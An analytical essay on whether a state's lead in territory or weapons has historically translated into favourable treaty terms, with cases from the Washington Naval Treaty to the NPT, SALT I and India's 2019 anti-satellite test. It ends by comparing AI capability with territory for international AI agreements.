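Between 2013 and 2015, China dredged sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, creating about 13 square kilometres of land, and then built runways and military facilities. Hastey treats China's advances in the South China Sea as faits accomplis and contrasts them with its restraint in the East China Sea, where it has not seized the Senkakus. In his model, a rising state may act well before it matches its rival's power if a seizure would do it little harm. Challenging Japan and its American ally would have harmed China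 much more than building on reefs.

The Philippines took China to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. It also held that construction does not change a reef's legal status, which depends on its natural condition. Mischief Reef, one of the seven reefs China had built on, is naturally under water at high tide and lies in an area where the Philippines has exclusive rights to resources. China had therefore broken the law by building there.

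China rejected the ruling and kept the islands, which have also influenced what other states ask for. In 2018, during talks between China and Southeast Asian states on a code of conduct for the South China Sea, Vietnam proposed a ban on building artificial islands. A ban on new construction would in effect grandfather everything China had already built.

Vietnam began its own large-scale dredging in 2021 instead of waiting for a ban, and by early 2025 had created well over half as much land in the Spratlys as China had. China's building did not stop a rival from doing the same. The 2016 arbitral ruling against China has also kept some value for the Philippines. President Rodrigo Duterte set it aside that year to improve relations with Beijing, but invoked it at the United Nations in 2020. Under his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the Philippines wrote its maritime rights under the ruling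 into national law in 2024.

#### Crimea and the later war in Ukraine

Russian troops without insignia took control of Crimea in February and March 2014, and Russia annexed it within weeks. According to The Economist, one widely used data set shows no large conquest between the late 1970s and the annexation of Crimea. Ukraine did not try to retake the peninsula by force at the time.

The negotiations soon stopped covering Crimea. The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 dealt with the fighting in eastern Ukraine and did not mention Crimea. In talks in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine offered to negotiate the status of Crimea over the next 15 years.

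The proposals of 2025 went further. Under American terms that leaked in April, the United States would have recognised Crimea as legally Russian. A 28-point American plan in November would have treated Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian de facto, meaning that others would accept Russia's control without necessarily accepting that it was lawful. The plan also required Ukraine to leave the part of Donetsk it still held. European governments answered with a draft in which talks on territory would start from the line of contact between the armies. In December Ukraine published a 20-point draft that set the de facto line at the positions troops held on the day of signature in four regions, which did not include Crimea.

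Even the drafts most favourable to Ukraine thus started from the existing front line. The drawback is that an army that expects the line to be fixed at signature has a reason to keep attacking until then. Ukraine still refused to recognise any of the occupied land as legally Russian.

In January 2018 The National Interest argued that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought in 2014 if Russia had tried to take Kyiv instead of only Crimea. When Russia did try in 2022, Ukraine fought and held the city. The war that followed was far longer than anything Russia had faced over Crimea, and Russia's losses were far greater.

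#### The Falklands

Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. Its military government expected Britain to protest and then accept the loss. Britain sent a fleet instead and recovered the islands by 14 June, in a war that killed about 900 people.

Argentina's seizure of the Falklands brought it better terms for a few weeks. In mid-May Britain offered to withdraw its forces if Argentina did the same, to let a UN administrator run the islands temporarily, and to negotiate their future without deciding the outcome in advance. Argentina rejected the offer, and Britain withdrew the offer just before its troops landed.

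The war left Argentina much worse off. In 1980 a British minister had explored giving Argentina formal sovereignty over the islands and leasing them back. After the war Britain refused to discuss sovereignty, gave the islanders full British citizenship and built a large air base. Argentina had misjudged whether Britain would fight for the islands and how much time there was to turn its temporary hold on them into an agreement.

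### How the law resists

International lawyers describe the problem with two Latin maxims. *Ex factis jus oritur* means that law arises from facts. Under this principle, the law should eventually recognise a state's rule over a place it has governed for a long time, if others have come to accept it. *Ex injuria jus non oritur* means that no right arises from a wrong, so a thief does not become the owner by keeping what he stole.

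For centuries the first maxim largely prevailed. According to Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others*, the 17th-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that states should honour even unjust peace treaties, because otherwise wars might never end. The 19th-century American jurist Henry Wheaton observed that almost every European state had first acquired its land by conquest and that long possession had then confirmed its title.

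The second maxim gained ground after the First World War. After Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, the US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, declared that the United States would not recognise the result. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits the use of force against another state's territory. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one party obtained it through the unlawful threat or use of force. A state that seizes land therefore cannot be sure that forcing the loser to sign a treaty will make its title lawful.

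Non-recognition is the usual way to apply this principle. Other governments treat the land as still belonging to its former owner, so they may refuse to accept passports issued there or to let their companies invest there. The policy rarely gets the land back by itself, but it preserves the owner's claim until conditions change. The United States never recognised the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the three countries could restore their independence as existing states instead of founding new ones.

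The policy depends on governments continuing to refuse recognition, and a powerful government can reverse its position, as the United States did in 2019 when it recognised Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights. The state that lost the territory can also give up its claim. India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, and Portugal recognised Indian sovereignty in 1974, after a revolution brought a new government to power.

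The law also doesn't seem to prevent small seizures. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman argues that states mainly avoid aggression that is likely to start a war, and that they still take land when the risk looks low. Many scholars had credited the decline of conquest after 1945 to a norm against changing borders by force, but he thinks most of the evidence for that explanation disappears once the data include small seizures.

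### A treaty that stops the clock in Antarctica

Non-recognition responds to a seizure after it happens, while the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 acts in advance by removing the legal reward for moving first. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. These three built bases and sent expeditions to strengthen their claims. In 1952, Argentine sailors at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that had come to rebuild a base.

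Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which took effect in 1961, no country has to give up its claim or recognise anyone else's. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had made no claims, kept whatever basis they had for making one. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does in Antarctica, including building stations, can support its claim or weaken another's.

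The rule has lasted. Argentina and Britain fought over the Falklands in 1982 but did not carry the war into the treaty area, where their claims still overlap. Conditions were favourable, though, because few people lived in Antarctica and nobody was making money from its minerals. The rule binds only countries that have joined the treaty.

A presence in Antarctica remained valuable despite Article IV. Countries that joined the treaty later get a vote in its meetings only if they show a serious interest by doing substantial research there, for instance by setting up a station. Decisions require consensus, so any country with a vote can block them. China opened its first Antarctic station in February 1985 and gained its vote that October.

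## What happened when states with a lead in weapons negotiated limits?

Under the Antarctic Treaty, building a station does not strengthen a country's legal claim to territory. Arms negotiators can't disregard existing battleships or missiles in the same way, because the states that have them won't agree to it, so they have to choose a baseline for the limits.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

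After the First World War, Britain had the largest fleet, and the United States and Japan were both building fast. The most important ships were capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers. On 12 November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap the capital ships they were building, start no new ones for ten years, and keep their tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6, with Japan at 6.

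Japan's navy wanted a 10 to 7 ratio of American to Japanese strength, but Hughes proposed 10 to 6 and denied that he had picked Japan's share. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram sent that month, he explained that the Americans had counted existing naval strength and given each country credit for work already done on unfinished ships. By that count, he wrote, the ratio was nearer 10 to 5, so 10 to 6 was generous.

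The ratio between navies depended heavily on how unfinished ships were counted. Suppose two navies each have ten finished ships and one also has ten that are half built. The navies are equal if only finished ships count, but the ratio is 15 to 10 if each half-built ship counts as half. The United States had the most to gain from counting unfinished ships. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records Hughes telling the French ambassador that, by early December, naval experts from the three countries had found no important difference in their figures but still disagreed about whether to count ships under construction.

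Britain gave up the most. It accepted equality with the United States, although it could have claimed some superiority based on the ships it had at sea, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. Many of those ships were becoming obsolete. Britain had the largest existing fleet but did not get the largest share, because everyone could see what the Americans might build next. Hughes described the choice as competing in production or stopping where they were, and neither Britain nor Japan could expect to win that competition. The United States stood to do best without a deal, but its position was less secure than it looked because Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships.

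#### The battleship Mutsu

Hughes's plan listed the Japanese battleship Mutsu as unfinished, so Japan would have to scrap it. Japan had commissioned the ship in late October, less than three weeks before the conference opened. *The Naval Ratio*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, said Japanese newspapers argued that Mutsu should therefore be treated like the California, the one ship in the American building programme that Hughes meant to keep. In December Japan accepted the ratio unconditionally, but its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, pleaded to keep Mutsu because people at home felt so strongly about it, according to *Disarmament*, another report in Papers Past.

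Hughes agreed, and had to rework his whole plan. Mutsu and its sister ship Nagato were of the latest type, designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. To restore the balance, the United States would finish two new battleships and scrap two old ones. Britain had only the Hood, which was partly of the newer type, so it was allowed to build two ships from scratch and would scrap four older ones, according to the official statement in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*. Hansard (1922), the record of Parliament, shows that Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons in May 1922 that Britain had no alternative if the ratios were to survive. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Mutsu led to five more battleships than Hughes had first proposed.

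The treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these figures for capital ships, in tons:

| Country | Kept at first | Kept once the new ships were ready | Long-term ceiling | Ceiling as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,850 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 558,950 | 525,000 | 100% |
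| Japan | 301,320 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |

Japan got a better ship by finishing Mutsu in time, but its share did not grow because the other two navies matched the gain. All three ended up with more modern fleets than Hughes had planned. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, thought Japan had made a good bargain. He thought Britain had too, because it could now build two modern ships that the first plan would not have allowed.

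Basing the limits on existing strength put France at a disadvantage because it had stopped building when the war began. The French argued that they would have had 500,000 tons of capital ships if they had kept building, and asked for 300,000. They got a ceiling of 175,000, the same as Italy.

The drafters used a cut-off date for aircraft carriers, then a new kind of ship. They classed every carrier that existed or was under construction on 12 November 1921 as experimental, so its owner could replace it at any age within the new limits. The conference opened that day, almost three months before the signing, so a carrier started during the talks did not qualify.

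#### How the ratio ended

Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for a promise by Britain and the United States not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which would have made it difficult for them to fight Japan near its own waters. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes readily agreed to this because he expected Congress to refuse money for such bases anyway. The article concludes that Japan came away dominant in its region despite its smaller fleet.

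The limits on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936. The powers competed instead in building cruisers, whose numbers they did not limit until the London treaty of 1930. The United States also let its advantage shrink by building less than the treaties allowed, and Congress did not authorise a navy of full treaty size until 1934.

By then Japan had seized Manchuria and its navy wanted equality. Early in 1934 Foreign Minister Hirota Koki told the Japanese parliament that he doubted whether limiting navies by ratio was rational, according to the American ambassador's report, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*. In December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. At a new conference in London it asked for equal limits, and the American side replied that equal armaments do not ensure equal security, because distances, bases and coastlines differ, according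 to a U.S. State Department telegram. Japan walked out in January 1936. In May Norman Davis told the Senate that neither Japan nor Italy had signed the new treaty (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). The following year Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The old limit had been 35,000.

The treaty protected this advantage for about fifteen years. Japan left while it was still industrially weaker than the United States, because its politics had changed and the officers who had always resented the ratio had gained influence.

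### The Baruch Plan, 1946

America's lead in 1946 was much greater. It was the only country with atomic bombs. It had only about half a dozen, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* by Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation in the talks that followed. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, thought another country might need several years to make a bomb.

On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material. He said in the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that countries would stop making bombs, dispose of the existing ones and hand over what they knew about producing them only after the authority had begun to operate, with inspectors and with punishments that no great power could veto.

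The main problem for Moscow was the order of the plan's steps. In the American study behind the plan, the authority would first survey uranium worldwide, and the United States would surrender its weapons and military laboratories last. Foreign inspectors would therefore have entered the Soviet Union years before the United States gave up its last bomb. Goldschmidt explains that the Soviet Union relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret to protect them from atomic attack. It had also made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations, and Baruch wanted to suspend the veto for atomic matters.

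Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed nearly the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons at once, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each government would police itself. He also said that the secret of atomic energy could not stay with one country or group of countries indefinitely, according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The official American history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, notes that he wanted to discuss enforcement only after the ban took effect.

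Each plan required the other side to give up its protection first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy while America still had the bomb. The Soviet plan would have required America to give up the bomb while it could not see what the Soviet Union was doing. Both sides faced a commitment problem, and the American lead made it worse because Washington also relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe.

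The Soviet Union did move towards accepting inspection. One of Gromyko's scientific advisers warned in October 1946 that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed a commission that would periodically inspect mines and atomic plants that national governments would keep. Goldschmidt considered this a new concession at the time, and later thought it very similar to the treaty that most of the world signed twenty years afterwards. The Western majority still held that atomic plants were too dangerous to leave to national governments.

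On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented it from going further. The *Security Council Official Records* (1947) show that Gromyko told the Council in February 1947 that the American proposals aimed at a monopoly for one country, and that this aim was an illusion because no such monopoly could last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

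Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes the Soviet refusal partly to Stalin's fear that the plan might preserve America's advantage, even briefly, when he was close to having a bomb of his own. But a fairer offer might have failed too. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had proposed a plan, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have abandoned the programme.

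Because of its monopoly, the United States also lost the help of an ally. In the summer of 1946, Congress passed a law that ended wartime atomic cooperation with Britain. Within months, the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) grandfathered in the states that already had nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, and China, which had first tested in October 1964. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its civilian nuclear material.

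The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after its cut-off date for recognising nuclear-weapon states. If the drafters had instead recognised any state that tested before it signed, a government close to a bomb would have had a strong reason to hurry, since one explosion would have put it permanently in the privileged group. The longer the talks went on, the more governments could have tested in time. Because the cut-off was already in the past, a test could no longer change a state's status. The United States and the Soviet Union did not present identical drafts until August 1967, so no government could read their joint text and then test before the cut-off.

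France and China both tested nuclear weapons while a test ban was being negotiated, then signed the ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids all future nuclear explosions, but states can still use what they learned from earlier ones. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996 and then stopped. China carried out its last test in July 1996, less than two months before the treaty opened for signature.

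A state that narrowly missed a past cut-off date may also refuse to join. India had been separating plutonium, a material for bombs, since the mid-1960s. It had fought a war with China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear weapon two years later. The proposed treaty would have recognised China's weapons while forbidding India's. Indian diplomats objected that it stopped new countries from getting the bomb but did not stop the five recognised nuclear powers from building more. The five promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. India also objected to the ban on nuclear explosions for civil purposes, such as digging canals, and to the lack of firm guarantees against a nuclear attack. It never signed, and Indian officials later called the arrangement nuclear apartheid.

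India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which it described as peaceful, and tested weapons openly in 1998. Pakistan tested its own within weeks. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites North Korea's departure as a withdrawal whose legitimacy other parties dispute.

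Yet about 190 states belong to the treaty, and far fewer have the bomb than many officials feared in the 1960s. South Africa dismantled six weapons and joined as a non-nuclear state in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. The treaty has limited legal recognition even more successfully than the spread of weapons. None of the four later nuclear powers has been recognized as a nuclear-weapon state. In 2008, however, the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their ban on civil nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspection, which restored much of the access India had lost 34 years earlier.

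The NPT protected the lead of five countries over everyone else, but it did not stop one of the five from overtaking another. In 1968 the Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States. The treaty did nothing to slow the Soviet buildup, and by the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union had more.

Goldschmidt dated this kind of division to February 1947, when peace treaties forbade five defeated countries (Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania) to have atomic weapons. In 1968 most governments accepted the division voluntarily, partly because they had no weapons programme to give up and partly because each wanted its neighbours to be bound as well. They were also promised help with civilian nuclear power.

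### Multiple warheads and SALT I, 1972

The United States chose not to limit its lead in missiles that could send several warheads to different targets, a technology called MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). In June 1970 it began deploying the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, and in 1971 its submarines began carrying missiles with about ten warheads each. The Soviet Union had not yet flight-tested anything comparable.

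The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, known as SALT, in November 1969. In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, enforced by on-site inspections. American engineers had already done a large part of their testing, so the ban would have left the United States with a nearly proven design and the Soviet Union with none. Moscow rejected the inspections and proposed a ban on producing and deploying MIRVs that still allowed testing. This would have let the Soviet Union catch up while the United States could not produce or deploy its own. Neither government pursued the subject much further.

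President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and 950 launchers at sea, compared with 1,054 and 710 for the United States. The Americans could accept smaller numbers because their missiles carried more warheads. In 1972 they had more than twice as many long-range warheads as the Soviet Union.

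Reluctance to give up the lead was only part of the reason for leaving MIRVs out. American officials also wanted extra warheads in case the Soviet Union built a large missile defence, and satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Still, the decision relied on a lead that turned out to be short. The Soviet Union began flight tests of MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them from about 1975, roughly five years after the Americans.

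The agreement had also protected a Soviet advantage in large missiles. It let the Soviet Union keep its roughly 300 launchers for the heaviest type and barred both sides from building more, while the United States had no missiles of that size. The extra size mattered much more once MIRVs let each missile carry several warheads instead of one. The new Soviet SS-18 could lift about seven times as much as a Minuteman III and carry up to ten warheads. At ten each, 308 SS-18s would carry 3,080 warheads, while America's 550 Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650.

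By the mid-1980s Soviet land-based missiles carried more than 6,000 warheads, compared with about 2,100 on American ones. The United States was still ahead in submarine warheads, but American planners now worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their silos. Henry Kissinger, who managed the talks as Nixon's national security adviser, had said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully.

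The unequal launcher limits did not last either. The US Senate demanded equal numbers in any later treaty, and in November 1974 the two governments agreed in principle that each could have a combined total of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. A version of these limits went into the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never approved. By the time the United States was ready to limit MIRVs, the Soviet Union had its own.

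### India's anti-satellite test, 2019

India had missed the 1967 cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. On 27 March 2019 it used a ground-launched missile to destroy one of its own satellites about 300 kilometres up. The United States, Russia and China had already destroyed satellites, and no treaty forbids such tests. If governments ever agree on a ban, those that have already tested will at least keep a proven weapon design, and they might also get a status like that of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

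Some evidence suggests that Indian officials had this in mind. On the day of the test, India's foreign ministry published questions and answers saying that India, as a major space power with proven technology, expected to help draft future law on preventing an arms race in space. Indian strategists had been more open than the ministry. Since China destroyed a satellite in 2007, they had argued that India should test before a new treaty could divide countries as the NPT had. A UN group of experts on arms in space, with an Indian member, was meeting in Geneva the week of India's test, but it broke up two days after the test without agreeing on a report.

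Other motives probably mattered more than fear of a ban. The government's main stated purpose was to protect India's satellites, and the Chinese test had made them look vulnerable. A national election was two weeks away, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the success on television himself. India's chief military scientist had said in 2012 that the country had the necessary technology, and a government that feared imminent exclusion would hardly have waited seven years. No official document released so far gives fear of a ban as the reason for the test, so it is best treated as a contributing motive.

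India has so far gained no special status from its 2019 anti-satellite test. In April 2022 the United States promised to conduct no more destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and that December 155 countries supported a UN resolution calling on others to do the same. India abstained. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't distinguish between countries that have tested and those that haven't.

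If the fear of exclusion did play a part, it shows a weakness of early cut-off dates. A date in the past prevents a rush to qualify during one negotiation, but the states it disadvantages may decide to act before anyone proposes a treaty next time.

### When a lead goes into the treaty

The states that accepted an unequal treaty while behind mostly did not expect to catch up soon, or were not trying to. Japan could not outbuild the United States when it signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, and most of the states that joined the NPT had no prospect of building a bomb. The Soviet Union and India did have that prospect when they refused the Baruch Plan in 1946 and the NPT in 1968, respectively. The Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972 while it was behind on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), but that agreement left it free to build them.

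Followers also got something they wanted. Japan received a freeze on its rivals' Pacific bases, and the non-nuclear states received civilian technology and some assurance about their neighbours. Baruch offered the Soviet Union eventual American disarmament, but only after the Soviets had given up the secrecy that protected them.

For a treaty to preserve a lead, the leader has to want a limit on the weapon it leads in, and the parties need a unit they can count. Battleship tonnage and nuclear explosions were fairly easy to verify, but the number of warheads inside a missile was not. In 1972 the United States preferred to keep its MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads, so SALT I temporarily left both it and the Soviet Union free to deploy them instead of preserving the American lead.

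These conditions tended to occur together, so it is impossible to tell from five cases how much each one mattered. The Soviet Union in 1946 expected to catch up, disliked the terms and distrusted the other side, and any of these might have been enough to make it refuse. The cases are also not independent, since India's experience with the NPT shaped how its strategists thought about space. All five are well known because one state had a conspicuous lead. A fair estimate of how often a lead helps would have to include the many arms talks in which no party was clearly ahead, and the talks that never began because the leading state saw no reason to negotiate.

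The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946, about as large as a lead in weapons can be, and it still did not get an agreement on its terms. That one case is enough to refute a general rule that a lead settles the terms of later agreements. The naval ratio of 1922 did become law, but Japan ended it by giving two years' notice.

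## How does AI capability differ from territory?

The delegates in Washington in 1921 could list every battleship by name and agree which ones to scrap. A country's AI capability is harder to list because it has several parts: the weights of its models, the code and methods that produced them, the people who know how to use those methods, and the compute that everything runs on. Only compute much resembles land or battleships. The table compares the other parts with territory.

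| Property | Territory | AI models and know-how | Turning a lead into treaty terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one party's holding exclude another's? | Yes | No, a rival can build or copy the same thing | Harder |
| Does it keep its value? | Usually for generations | Only until rivals match it or newer models replace it | Harder |
| Can others see it? | Yes | Only in part | Harder |
| Can the holder divide it or hand it back? | Yes | It can share access but cannot prove that no copy remains | Easier to keep, harder to trade |
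| Does it produce more of itself? | Slowly, through resources and population | Perhaps quickly, through AI that does AI research | Easier, if the leader's gains outpace its rival's |
| Who holds it? | A state | Mostly companies | Harder |
| Does the law forbid acquiring it? | Yes, if by force | Generally no | Easier |

### Exclusion and lasting value

Two countries can have equally good AI models at the same time, but Argentina and Britain could not both hold the Falklands. This difference changes what the leader needs from a treaty. A state that has seized land wants legal title, which its rival can grant by giving up its claim to land it has already lost. An AI leader does not need title because nobody disputes that it owns its models. To turn its lead into treaty terms, it needs its rival to promise not to build something the rival otherwise could. That is a lot to ask of a country that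 expects to succeed, and India refused a similar request in 1968 when it declined to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Unlike territory, a lead in AI does not exclude anyone else from having the same capability, and it is also easier to steal. A spy who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord concludes that even with security that strict, rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader.

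Land usually keeps its value during negotiations. An AI model loses much of its bargaining value once a rival has one as good, and rivals have recently caught up within months. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and the American lead in multiple-warhead missiles lasted long enough to matter at the signing. An eight-month lead would have run out well before then. A leader can avoid this by releasing better models throughout the talks, but its bargaining position then depends on continued progress, which it cannot guarantee.

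### Visibility

A new model can't affect a rival's offer if the rival doesn't know about it. In the earlier example, the leader could get 40 without a deal and its rival 20, so they split benefits of 100 into 60 and 40. If the rival doesn't know about the leader's new model, it still believes that each side would get 20 without a deal, and it offers an even split. The leader can accept 50, or it can hold out for 60 and tell the rival about the model.

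Troops on a disputed island are still there after a rival has seen them, but revealing what an AI model can do may destroy the advantage it gives. Suppose a model has found flaws in the software that controls a rival's power grid. If the leader proves this by naming the flaws, the rival will fix them. If the leader names none, the rival may suspect a bluff.

Anyone can test a released model, but tests give only a rough idea of how useful the model would be in a conflict. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each might enter a confrontation expecting to win. In a negotiation, each might expect better terms than the other would offer.

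Poor visibility also makes it hard to write a lead into a treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles had different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation from the warheads. AI has no comparable test. Researchers are learning to interpret how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

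### Division, return and growth

States can divide land along almost any line and can give it back, as Israel did when it returned Sinai to Egypt in exchange for peace. Half of a model's weights file is of little use, but a government could divide access to the model, for instance by letting another country's scientists use it for medical research on servers that the developer controls. Access may be easier to offer than land because the leading country keeps its own copy of the model.

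A capability is much harder to hand back than territory. A developer can delete its weights in front of inspectors, but the inspectors would have to know that no copy remained elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies a similar difficulty with monitoring models in use, since the monitors must know about every running copy. One approach it recommends is to keep the weights inside a single data centre with strong enough security, and to watch that data centre closely. This could work for a model that the developer had guarded from the start, but it could not show that nobody had copied an older model before the inspectors came.

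An AI leader therefore can't bargain by offering to give back what it gained, as Israel did with Sinai. But negotiators have little choice but to start from existing models, which favours grandfathering them. In that respect, an advance in AI is easier to turn into treaty terms than occupied territory, which the loser can demand back.

A state that gains territory can use it to gain more, as in Fearon's model, though the weaker state can limit each gain by threatening to fight. An AI company can use its current model to help build the next one without needing a concession from anyone. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI could speed up work on its own software, on better chips and on the factories that make them, and they think early stages of this may already be visible in AI engineering.

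But a rival's models help the rival too. If both countries' capabilities double every year, a leader that is six months ahead stays six months ahead. Its lead grows only if its progress speeds up more than its rival's does. In that case the leader could expect better terms next year, which would give it a reason to postpone the treaty and its rival a reason to settle early or resist. Anthropic expects the lead to grow.

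### Owners and the law

A government that has seized land can order its troops to leave, but most AI capability belongs to companies. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Governments outside the United States have supported investments in national computing capacity, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These investments made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI found that companies appear to own most of this capacity too.

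Before a government can trade away part of a lead, it needs domestic laws that let it control what companies build and sell. A rival may also doubt that those laws would survive a court case or the next election. This makes a lead harder to turn into treaty terms, even though few companies are involved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that international rules would need to cover only the five to ten largest developers.

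The law, however, favours the AI leader. International law now forbids taking territory by force, which gives other governments a ground for refusing to recognise a conquest. No international rule forbids a company from training a stronger model. An advance that broke no rule gives other governments no ground for non-recognition, and a treaty that took that advance as its starting point would not be void for rewarding an unlawful use of force. Non-recognition would also do an AI leader little harm, because a model works equally well without other governments' approval.

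Smuggled chips are the closest thing in AI to unlawfully occupied land. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. If a treaty based each country's allowance on the compute it already had, the United States could argue that these chips should not count because they had arrived in breach of American export controls. China would probably answer that it had never accepted those controls.

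### Can knowledge be given up?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a limited sense, contrary to what many people believe. Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully write down. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. Textbooks preserve the physics of the bomb, but the skills of designing and building one survive only if experienced people pass them on.

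Their first evidence came from the Los Alamos laboratory, where American scientists designed the bomb. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the 1995 article, recounts that in May 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple, such as shaping metals and making explosives go off at exactly the same moment.

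MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even their best computer programs only approximated a real explosion, and that designing weapons required judgement formed through years of work and testing. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking.

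Other countries' attempts to copy the bomb were the third kind of evidence. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The British took five, even though some of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos and written a manual from memory. They changed the design twice and ended up filling gaps between the explosive parts with adhesive tape.

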